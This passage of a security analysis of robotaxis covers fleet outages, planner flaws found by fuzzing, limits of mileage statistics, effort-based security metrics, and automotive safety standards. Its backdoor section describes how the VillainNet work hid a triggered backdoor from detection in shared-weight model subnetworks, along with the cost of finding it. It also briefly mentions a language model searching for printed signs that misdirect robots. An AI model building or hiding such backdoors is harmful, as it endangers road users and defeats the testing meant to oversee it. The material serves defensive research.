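| 10 or more | 100% or more | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

At eight requests a minute, the wait is barely noticeable, so a company that monitors only its average response time would not notice a problem. If requests then rise by a quarter, to ten a minute, the delay grows without limit.

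If requests stay at 12 a minute for 55 minutes, the time between the surge in San Francisco and the suspension of service, 110 cars will be waiting, and the next one will wait 11 minutes. If the rate then falls to eight, the operators need another 55 minutes to clear the backlog. A similar backlog may partly explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service. Cars also remained on the road after the suspension because they still had to park or return to a depot, in some cases past the same dark signals.

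In a real fleet, the delay has a limit because a waiting car does not send a second request. With 829 cars and the ten operators of the example, the longest wait would be about 83 minutes, by which time the whole fleet would be standing still.

Hiring more operators lets a company help more cars at once, but it is an expensive way to prepare for a rare day. Staffing for a normal day is based on how often each car needs help and assumes that cars need it at different times. A power cut can make many cars need help at once, and so could an attacker. To stop many cars, an attacker would need to confuse only enough of them to exceed the operators' capacity.

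### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving calls at 8:57 PM about driverless cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that they did not pull over and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) notes that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of them from behind. The police reported no injuries.

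The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into traffic, and Fortune (2026) says people were stuck for up to two hours. One passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent in seconds, who said there was a "network fault". Another, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said the system cut off every attempt to use the button and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls. As in San Francisco, the help line had too little capacity for an event that affected many cars at once.

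Accounts differ on how many cars stopped. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, while 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days later, gives 80 to 100. The size of the fleet is even less certain. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan alone, but The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports only "hundreds" across more than a dozen cities.

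The fleet size matters for working out what failed. If Wuhan had 1,000 robotaxis, about a tenth stopped, which would suggest a fault in one part of the network or one group of cars. But the count may include only the cars that got in someone's way. If the fleet was much smaller, the fault may have reached nearly every car on the road.

The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. The 100-day column says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, the remote servers that support the fleet, which triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. This fits the agent's remark about the network and the fact that so many cars stopped together. But neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and Baidu had still not done so in early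 September.

None of these accounts mentions an attack, but if the column is right, an attacker could have stopped the same cars by interrupting the same link, without touching them.

This kind of event can barely affect ordinary reliability figures. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars running around the clock is out of action for one hour in every 1,000, at random times. Each car is then available 99.9% of the time, and on average one is stopped at any moment. If a cloud failure also stops every car for one hour a year, availability per car falls only to about 99.89%, but the city has 1,000 stopped cars during that hour. To assess this risk, regulators need a separate figure for how many cars one fault can stop.

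Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Chinese regulators then stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which kept every robotaxi company from adding cars to its fleet or entering new cities. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits in July. Residents saw Apollo Go cars in Wuhan again that month, some with safety drivers. By August people could book rides in three outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Riders in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time, but no car accepted the trip.

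### Cones and crowds

In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Unlike in most attacks on sensors, the sensors work correctly here: they detect a real object on the car, and stopping is a sensible response. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but a remote operator cannot, so the car stays stopped until someone on the street helps. The method is crude, and each cone stops only one car.

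In 2025 about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time. Such a prank can cause trouble even if every car works properly, since each is only responding to a booking. It closely resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until real users cannot reach it. A robotaxi company can defend itself by refusing further pickups in the area, but then residents cannot get a ride.

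Both pranks are easy to recognize, but a car that stops because of rubbish at the side of the road looks like it has a software fault, and the people responsible may have left long before.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for objects of this kind. They reasoned that companies fear a fatal crash much more than a blocked road, so their planning software will tend to be too cautious. An attacker could exploit that caution with things that break no traffic rule, such as a parked bicycle.

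The main difficulty was to define when a stop is unjustified. The team wrote rules that they called planning invariants, each of which combines a driving situation, limits on where objects may be, and what the car should then do. For example, if every stationary object lies outside the lane, the car should keep going. Their program, PlanFuzz, then did the following:

1. It placed objects at random in a recorded driving scene and shifted any that broke the limits to the nearest permitted position.
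2. It ran the planner and measured how close the code had come to a decision to stop.
3. It kept the scenes that came closest, altered them slightly and tried again.

The measurement in step 2 makes the search efficient. A planner's output is usually just "go" or "stop", which doesn't show what to change. But the code makes that decision by comparing numbers, such as the width of the free space and the width of the car, and PlanFuzz tracked how far apart those numbers were. It found each flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a standard testing tool without these features found none in 24 hours.

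The team used PlanFuzz to test planners from two versions of Baidu's Apollo and from Autoware in eight kinds of simulated driving situation, and found nine flaws. They gave the planners the true positions of all objects, so perception errors could not have caused the results.

| Situation | Flaws | What triggers them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 3 | Objects or vehicles outside the car's lane | Permanent stop or emergency braking |
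| Crossing a junction | 3 | Parked bicycles, or pedestrians who are standing still or leaving | Permanent stop or emergency braking |
| Changing lanes or passing an obstacle | 3 | A vehicle close behind, or an object clear of the car's path | Car stays in its lane or stops for good |

One of the lane-following flaws comes down to simple arithmetic. Apollo 5.0 kept 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object. If a narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide and there are objects just outside both edges, the software calculates the usable width as

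2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. Autoware kept an even larger distance, and in a simulation it stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes at the roadside and had still not moved half an hour later.

Wan and colleagues repeated the Autoware case with a real car in a parking lot. A person drove past a box and a bin while the lidar recorded them. When the researchers ran the planner on this recording, it planned a stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the flaw does not depend on simulated data, though Autoware was not controlling the car. It is less clear how far the results apply to today's robotaxis, because both systems were open-source versions from several years ago and a company's own planner may use different margins. The paper also describes a Waymo car that got stuck beside cones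 that were not blocking its way. Remote staff intervened twice and made matters worse, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes. The researchers suspected that the planner was at fault but could not confirm it.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from deliberately cautious settings and are harder to repair. To fit through the 2.7-metre lane, Apollo would have to accept a gap of less than 30 centimetres on each side, which may be too small at normal speed. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, so that the car could drive slowly past the boxes. Such a rule would have to account for more than speed, and they left its design to later work.

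### What has changed since the outages

Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when its cars' requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so staff can react before a backlog builds up. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests.

The second change addresses the cause of the overload, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added out of caution. The cars also have to receive the information, and an earthquake could cut power and phone service together. San Francisco's emergency planners worry more about that than about a repeat of December's outage.

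The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises, and data on where and how long cars stop. In response to the regulator's questions, Waymo said the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. In May 2026 the regulator's staff asked the company how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco outage and the risk of blocked trolley tracks. Staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

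As the 100-day column describes it, China's June 2026 draft of a mandatory national standard required a car to handle the situation with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Regulators approved the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The standard specifies when a car must begin its minimal-risk strategy and how it must carry it out, and it requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver.

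A robotaxi that loses its connection could leave the main road and park, as long as its sensors and driving software still work. On an elevated ring road, that may mean driving some distance to the next exit without outside help. Stopping in the middle lane would seem to fall short of the standard of human drivers, who keep driving when they lose their phone signal. But the robotaxi should probably not carry on as normal for long, since its passengers cannot reach an agent and it receives no warnings about the road ahead.

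## What robotaxi mileage can show about attacks

Robotaxi companies cite the distance their cars have driven as evidence of safety. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Baidu (2026) reports more than 390 million kilometres, or about 242 million miles, for its Apollo Go fleet by the end of October. Records this long can show that accidents are rare. They are much weaker evidence about attacks, because the number of crashes attackers cause depends on what the attackers do as well as on how well the cars resist them.

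### From miles to a failure rate

Suppose that a certain kind of failure is equally likely in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before it. If λ is the average number of failures per mile, the chance of driving d miles without one is

R(d) = exp(−λd).

A fleet that averages one failure per 100 million miles has a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without a failure and a 37% chance of driving 100 million without one.

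A company has to estimate λ from its record. If the failure has never happened in n miles, the company can calculate the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of no failures over that distance, 5% being the usual threshold. Setting exp(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Miles without the failure | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
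|---|---|
| 200 million | 1.5 |
| 242 million (Apollo Go's total) | 1.2 |
| 271.3 million (Waymo's total) | 1.1 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 |

Low bounds take a long time to reach. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, it would need another 13 years to reach 3 billion miles, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

The rule works only for a clearly defined event that has not happened. Baidu calls its safety record outstanding but gives no crash counts alongside the total, and it does not say how many of the kilometres were driven with a safety driver on board. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which events the 1.2 in the table applies to.

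Waymo publishes much more data. Its figures imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The rate is uncertain because three is a small number, but the standard 95% interval is 0.2 to 3.2 such crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than the average driver. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to make the same comparison for deaths alone.

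### What has to stay the same

A past crash rate predicts future crashes only if conditions stay similar. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) explain that the exponential formula holds for software only if the chance of failure does not drift over time and the outcome on one input depends only weakly on earlier inputs. They consider both conditions plausible for accidental failures.

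Even without attackers, a robotaxi fleet does not fully meet the first condition. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data gets appreciable snow, so the record cannot show how the cars would perform in snow. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each version. If the newest version had driven 20 million of those miles without a certain failure, those miles alone would support an upper bound no lower than 15 failures per 100 million miles. But the company knows in advance when it will enter a new city or release new software, and can test for the change beforehand. Waymo approves each release through a separate safety process and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

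Attackers can change the conditions without warning. Attempts may jump because someone has published a method or a war has started, as satellite interference did around Iran in early 2026. Attackers also seek out the rare situations that a car handles worst.

The second condition also fails, because cars with the same software share its flaws, so crashes caused by attacks would probably come in clusters. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about computers, where some vulnerabilities allow many further breaches with little effort after the first. A fleet of 1,000 cars with the same software provides a lot of driving experience, but it does not provide 1,000 independent tests of whether that software has a flaw.

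### Attempts and their chance of success

The rate of crashes caused by attacks is the product of two quantities:

crashes per mile = attempts per mile × chance that an attempt causes a crash.

Only the second quantity describes the car. The table compares two imaginary cars over 200 million miles. An attempted attack succeeds 80% of the time against the fragile car and 0.1% of the time against the resistant one.

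| | Fragile car | Resistant car |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes at one attempt per billion miles | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| Chance of a clean record | 85% | 99.98% |
| Expected crashes at one attempt per million miles | 160 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a clean record | Practically zero | 82% |

While attacks are rare, both cars will probably have no crashes caused by them. If attempted attacks then become a thousand times as common, the expected number of crashes for the fragile car over the same distance is 160, although the car itself has not changed.

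The clean record barely helps to distinguish a resistant car from a fragile one. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to have either should raise the probability of the resistant car only to 54% after 200 million clean miles. The record does limit the product of the attack rate and the chance that an attack succeeds, so it rules out a fragile car that is attacked often, but not one that nobody attacks.

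### Attacks that the record would miss

All this assumes that investigators recognize an attack when it causes a crash. Waymo's data sort crashes by type, such as rear-end or intersection crashes, and have no category for deliberate interference. Some attacks leave little trace, such as shining a laser at a car and switching it off after the car brakes. If investigators recognize only one in ten attacks that cause crashes, zero known cases in 271.3 million miles gives an upper bound of 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the figure in the first table.

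To match police data on human drivers, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a false obstacle made the car brake and two vehicles behind it collided with each other, that crash would not count. The comparison also leaves out stops that do not lead to a crash, such as when a blockade keeps a robotaxi in the road for an hour, so the distance driven is better evidence about safety than about availability.

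### Effort in place of miles

In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by how much effort an attacker has to spend. Security ratings of the time, such as those in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, graded the safeguards built into a computer system. A higher grade did not guarantee that the system would resist attacks better in use.

Running time is a poor measure too, because a system that nobody attacks may run indefinitely without a breach. An attacker can also study the design offline or practise on another copy, and the target's clock does not record any of this work. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced the time to the next failure with the effort to the next breach, E. The counterpart of the reliability function is

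R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort e. Suppose, with invented figures, that a breach takes 2,000 hours of skilled work on average and that the exponential formula applies. The system then has a 90% chance of withstanding someone who spends 200 hours and a 37% chance of withstanding someone who spends 2,000.

To convert a system's resistance to a given attack effort into crashes per mile or per year, a company would also need to know how much effort attackers will put in over that distance or time. Littlewood and colleagues set that question aside because the answer is hard to obtain and varies with the setting. Resistance to a given effort is closer to a property of the system itself. Measuring effort also distinguishes an afternoon's prank from a year-long project, which a simple count of attempts would treat as equal.

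### Objections from the proposal's own authors

Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and raised most of the difficulties themselves. Effort has no natural unit, because it combines money, time, skill and experience. A bribe, for example, takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size.

It is also unclear whether the exponential formula applies. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. But they also learn from failures, which has the opposite effect. The two effects might cancel out and leave the formula roughly right, though nobody had the data to check. Some systems might withstand unlimited effort, in which case R(e) would level off above zero and the average effort to a breach would be infinite.

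The simplest model for adding up different attackers' effort treats 1,000 people who spend an hour each as being as dangerous as one team that spends 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this, and the attacks on autonomous vehicles support their doubt. A thousand beginners could not each spend an hour and build the roadside system that tracked and blinded a moving car's lidar, but they could easily try a thousand different printed signs on a robot that reads text.

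A deeper objection is that nobody can list all possible attacks, because part of an attacker's job is to invent new ones. Reliability theory assumes that engineers could in principle list every input a program might receive. Littlewood and colleagues were not sure how much this difference matters, since nature also produces inputs that nobody anticipated, and the owner sees something unexpected in both cases. They concluded that probability was still the right tool but that the details needed experiments.

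### Experiments with volunteer attackers

One suggested experiment was to have "tame" attackers attack a chosen system, record what they did and interview them about their effort and rewards. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) describes a pilot experiment to find out whether researchers could collect such data.

A doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), reports two experiments in which a group of people attacked a computer system under observation. The attacks fell into three phases, and most belonged to what the thesis calls the standard attack phase. A statistical test showed it was "not improbable" that an exponential distribution could describe the attackers' behaviour in that phase.

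This result is encouraging but limited support for the 1993 proposal, because it covers only one of the three phases and a test with too little data can fail to reject a wrong model. The choice of model also greatly affects the estimated chance of success for attackers who spend relatively little effort. In the earlier example, an attacker with 200 hours had a 9.5% chance. If a breach instead requires two stages that take 1,000 hours each on average, the mean is still 2,000 hours but the chance falls to 1.8%. The thesis suggests models with several phases for systems in which the exponential assumption fails.

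Attacking a car can also take different kinds of effort from attacking a conventional computer. Someone who attacks a car's sensors may need a laboratory, special equipment and a place beside the road, as well as working hours. An experiment would have to record these separately, because a company might make the equipment harder to obtain without changing how long the work takes.

### When AI does the searching

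AI tools can reduce the human effort needed to find a flaw, as a language model did in the 2025 search for printed signs that misdirect robots. In the example with a mean of 2,000 hours, suppose a tool makes an attacker ten times as productive. Someone with 200 hours can then do what used to take 2,000, and the system's chance of withstanding them drops from 90% to 37%, even though the system itself hasn't changed, as with the rise in attempts.

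Attacks that consist mostly of searching for a flaw will probably become easier faster than attacks that consist mostly of aiming. Software can search for weak points in driving code, or for persuasive wording, by running thousands of trials on a copy of the system. It helps less with physical work, such as keeping a laser on a car that passes at 60 kilometres an hour. Once someone has found a flaw and shared it, later attackers need even less effort, which is why Littlewood and colleagues defined effort-to-breach in terms of the first breach that uses a particular vulnerability.

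Defenders can use the same tools, and unlike most attackers, a manufacturer has the source code, the complete vehicle and the chance to search for flaws before release. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the manufacturer finds and repairs flaws before someone else exploits them. An estimate such as "2,000 expert hours" goes out of date as tools improve. It is useful only if it states which tools the experts had, and the company needs to repeat the test when much better tools appear.

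### Backdoors

Mileage reveals least about backdoors, which are behaviours that someone hides in an AI model during development and that stay dormant until a trigger appears. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that time in use is meaningless as a measure of security for such hidden faults, because the attacker does the work before the system goes into service and setting off the fault afterwards is likely to be trivial. They therefore left these faults out of their model and suggested estimating separately the probability that a system contains none.

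Suppose that a trigger needs two conditions at once. The car must be in a driving mode that it uses for one mile in 1,000, and its camera must see a mark that appears by chance once in a million miles. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in a billion miles. The chance that this happens at least once in 200 million miles is

1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

A fleet with the backdoor therefore has an 82% chance of driving that distance without triggering it. Whoever planted the backdoor can trigger it deliberately by waiting for the right mode and holding up the mark.

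Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, built a backdoor with two conditions of this kind. They worked with SuperNets, models that can contain up to 10 quintillion (10^19) smaller networks sharing one set of weights. A car with a SuperNet could use a slow, accurate subnetwork while driving carefully through a storm, and a faster but less accurate one at higher speed in clear weather.

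Shared weights can make a backdoor easier to detect. When the team trained a SuperNet in the usual way on images with a coloured square and a false label, nearly every subnetwork learned to give the false label whenever the square appeared, so testing any one of them would have exposed the backdoor. VillainNet instead trains the chosen subnetwork to give the false label while training others to ignore the square, with more emphasis on those that differ most from the target.

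The paper's headline success rate is about 99% when the chosen subnetwork is active, but in the 12 tests on traffic signs the rate ranged from 75.0% to 99.6%, depending on the target. The poisoned models still read about 94% to 96% of ordinary signs correctly, so normal driving would give little reason for suspicion. The attack was not perfectly isolated to the chosen subnetwork, since in one test on everyday images a subnetwork the team had not targeted also gave the false label 72.3% of the time.

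### The cost of finding a hidden trigger

To estimate how hard the backdoor is to find, Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each of 12 poisoned models. On average, a defender would have to check 66 subnetworks to find one that showed signs of the backdoor, so testing would take 66 times as much work as for an ordinary model. The figure ranged from 15 to 250. A defender who wants a 95% chance of success needs about three times as many checks, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, which is nearly 200 in the average case and about 750 in the hardest.

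Even these numbers may be too low. The team had the trigger, so they could measure how often each subnetwork responded to it, and they counted a subnetwork as detectable if that rate was clearly higher than normal. In the hardest case, none of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks gave the false label on more than 11.1% of triggered images, while a clean model did so on about 3%. A defender who did not know what the trigger looked like could easily miss that difference.

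However, a car would use only a tiny fraction of the 10 quintillion subnetworks. According to the paper, real systems would probably choose those with the best balance of speed and accuracy. A manufacturer could approve 20 of them, test each one and block the rest. A backdoor in one obscure subnetwork is useless to an attacker if the car never selects it. Spreading the backdoor across subnetworks that need similar amounts of computation makes it more likely to be active at the right time, but also easier to find. On average, 59 of 1,000 sampled subnetworks showed signs of the spread-out backdoor, compared with 15 for the best-hidden version.

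Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, announced that VillainNet would almost certainly succeed once triggered and give attackers control of the vehicle. It described a robotaxi whose response to rain sets off the attack. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they tested image classifiers rather than a car. Rain alone would only select the subnetwork, and the coloured square would still have to appear in the image. The attacker also needs to tamper with the model or its training and to know how the car selects subnetworks. The tampering could happen through an employee, malware on the training computers or a ready-made model from an outside supplier. Training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 hours of processor time, which gives companies a reason to use ready-made models.

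Other backdoors need no visible mark as a trigger. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of nearby vehicles. An attacker could stage these movements with a few cars, and they leave nothing behind on the road. In *BADControl*, which describes backdoors in a vehicle's controllers, a backdoored adaptive cruise control crashed in every trial, while the same system without the backdoor never crashed. A leading tool for finding conditions that make a self-driving system fail found only one crash.

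That result suggests that even a deliberate search for failures can miss a backdoor, so ordinary mileage is very unlikely to do better. One of the defences in *BADControl* limits how much a controller can amplify any signal, which reduces the harm from a backdoor even if nobody has found its trigger.

### Adding tests to miles

A long clean record still shows that successful attacks of a recognizable kind have been rare in the places and years it covers, and a rise in unexplained crashes would be an early warning. Ordinary driving also contains natural versions of some attacks. Cars lose satellite signals between tall buildings and receive stray pulses from other lidars, so the mileage tests how well the cars tolerate such errors when no attacker has chosen them to do the most harm.

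Red-team tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, can measure the chance of success directly because the testers make the attempts themselves. The rule used for miles also applies to attempts, so if 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If a fleet faced one attempt per billion miles, it would have to drive 300 billion miles to face that many.

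The company can then state what it expects at different levels of attack:

| Attempts by real attackers | Upper bound on crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| One per billion miles | 0.001 |
| One per million miles | 1 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 100 |

A claim in this form remains valid if attacks become more common, because the reader only has to use a different row, but not if attackers find a better method. The 1% applies to the kinds of attack the testers tried, with the skills, tools and time they had. Varied attempts are also stronger evidence than repeats of one attack. A software update could make the result obsolete.

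The company also has to know how good its testers are. Littlewood and colleagues suggested comparing the breaches an owner notices during a security test with those an all-knowing observer would see, and using the difference to correct the owner's estimates. A manufacturer could approximate this by planting harmless backdoors in test copies of its model without telling the testers where they are. If the testers find only four of ten planted backdoors, their failure to find one in the real model is weak evidence that it has none.

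## Safety and security standards for automated vehicles

A carmaker must use its tests and mileage to argue that a car is safe enough to sell. The main standards for that argument sort failures by whether a part broke, a part worked but wasn't good enough, or someone attacked the car. The safety and security standards also use different methods to rate risk, which can produce very different ratings for the same event, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for a nonexistent obstacle.

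### How the standards divide the causes

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic (E/E) systems, such as the Paccar radar software's failure to save a setting. The draft third edition (ISO, 2026) "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong.

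ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns cars that behave dangerously when nothing has broken, because their specification or abilities fall short. The standard (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. A circumstance that provokes such a mistake is called a triggering condition.

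Avižienis and colleagues would call both kinds of cause faults. ISO acknowledges that these shortcomings could be seen as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different remedies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that engineers then have to keep two sets of documents consistent. Some problems also involve both kinds of cause. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens, which is a hardware fault, that lets in moisture, which is an environmental one.

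ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO wrote with the engineering society SAE, covers attacks. It requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risk from the first concept until the vehicle is scrapped, but it "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions", according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021). ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts the two safety standards to AI components and covers unsafe outputs from them.

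These documents are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 is law in the countries that apply it, and the European Union has required it for all new cars since July 2024. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) also gives the standards some indirect force. It requires approval authorities to employ people who know automotive risk assessment, and a footnote names ISO 26262, an early version of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples.

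| Document | Covers | Current version | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | 2018 | Ballot on the draft third edition opened in October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate functions | 2022 | Working draft since July 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | 2021 | Second edition, at least three years' work |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | 2024 | Possible conversion to a full standard |
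| UN Regulation 155 | Attacks | Amended to January 2025 | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Draft | Could take effect in early 2027 |

The revisions are unlikely to remove the boundaries soon. The ISO 21448 working draft listed by ISO (2026) still excludes "cybersecurity threats". According to Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), work on the new security standard was expected to begin only in 2026.

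### The phantom obstacle as a safety hazard

As the software company itemis describes the safety method, engineers first combine a driving situation and a malfunction into a hazardous event, then rate its severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 to S3, with S3 meaning life-threatening injuries. Exposure, the probability of the driving situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with C3 meaning that fewer than 90% of the people involved could avoid harm.

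Together the ratings set an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. If every rating is at least 1, their sum gives the same level as the standard's table: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. The ratings below are invented for a car that brakes hard for no reason.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
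|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver, vehicle close behind | 3 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Driverless car, vehicle close behind | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |
| Driverless car, motorcycle close behind on an icy bridge | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |
| The same, if someone waits for that moment to attack | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

With no driver to press the accelerator, the requirement rises by one level. It then falls by two because the icy bridge is a rare situation. This reduction is reasonable for a malfunction, which happens regardless of who is behind the vehicle. But an attacker can wait until the motorcycle arrives, so that the rare situation is present in every attack.

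ISO 26262 would never produce the last row because it does not cover attacks. Setting exposure to the maximum for every hazard would be a poor remedy, since it would raise most dangerous events to the top levels even though few cars will be attacked. The D rating applies only if there is an attack, and someone still has to judge how likely that is. Level D's target is also unsuitable because it covers only random hardware failures. The standard suggests fewer than one dangerous failure of this kind per 100 million hours, and a car could meet that target while braking for every false laser echo.

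ISO 21448 has a similar difficulty. It lets a company derive an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics. Suppose the company accepts one crash per 100 million kilometres, and one in ten false stops causes a crash. The car may then make one false stop every 10 million kilometres. If an attacker times the stops so that each one causes a crash, the same rate of false stops produces ten times the accepted number of crashes.

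### The same obstacle as a security risk

The security method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), starts from the damage an attack could do. Analysts rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, so a crash rated S3 under that standard is rated severe in TARA.

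Analysts rate attack feasibility (how easily someone could carry out the attack) instead of exposure. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the standard leaves the choice of method open and offers three examples. In one, analysts add up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. The table uses the standard's example points and risk matrix, but the judgements about each attack are invented. The last column covers an attack that Gupta and Passerone describe, in which an electronic display shows the car's camera an object that isn't there.

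| | Build a roadside laser system | Reuse a finished laser system | Show a picture on a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 15 | 5 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |
| Risk, from 1 to 5, if the impact is severe | 2 | 4 | 5 |

When several attacks lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of rating the threat by the most feasible attack, so the phantom obstacle gets the highest risk rating, 5. If the car also has a lidar that overrules the camera, the displayed image may fail to fool the car, and the rating would fall to 4. Once someone has built a working laser system and passed it on, the risk from a laser attack rises from 2 to 4.

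The risk rating also depends on the method chosen. Another example in the standard rates feasibility only by how remote the attacker can be, from attacks over a network as the easiest to those that need physical access as the hardest. An analyst who counted the roadside display as physical access would give the attack a very low feasibility and a risk of 2. That rating could affect what gets tested, because under Regulation 155 approval authorities are to focus their test samples on risks that the assessment rates as high.

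TARA accounts for the attacker but may pay little attention to the driving situation. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) points out that analysts mostly rate risks at the design stage and often ignore what the vehicle is doing. Losing GPS is a nuisance in a car park but may be dangerous on a highway. The safety method does account for the situation, but it assumes that nobody chooses it. To combine the two methods, analysts would have to identify the situation in which an attack does the most harm and rate how easily an attacker could arrange that situation or wait for it.

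Further guidance may bring the safety and security standards a little closer together. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes planned cybersecurity assurance levels, which would set how rigorous security work should be, much as the A-to-D levels do for safety work.

### Stickers and echoes that break into nothing

It is unclear which standard covers an attack that puts stickers on a stop sign, because the attack does not change any software or enter a network. ISO 21448 covers the effects of weather and "passive infrastructure", which should include a faded sign. Stickers may have the same effect on the camera, but the standard excludes them if they count as a cybersecurity threat. Its definition of misuse also excludes "use of the system with the intention to cause harm", but this does not determine whether the standard covers stickers, because a person putting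 them on a sign is not using the car.

Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection "from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". Its list of threats includes holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor, which suggests that an attack can count without breaking into a computer. A narrow reading of the definition would exclude the sticker attack because every component still works. Several attacks on autonomous vehicles do match entries on the list.

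| Attack | Closest entry in Regulation 155 |
|---|---|
| False satellite signals | Spoofed messages, with satellite navigation as an example |
| False laser echoes | Interference with wireless systems or sensors |
| Backdoor in a model from a supplier | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack |
| Attack that cuts a fleet off from its servers | Disruption of back-end services that vehicles rely on |
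| Stickers or printed instructions on a sign | None |

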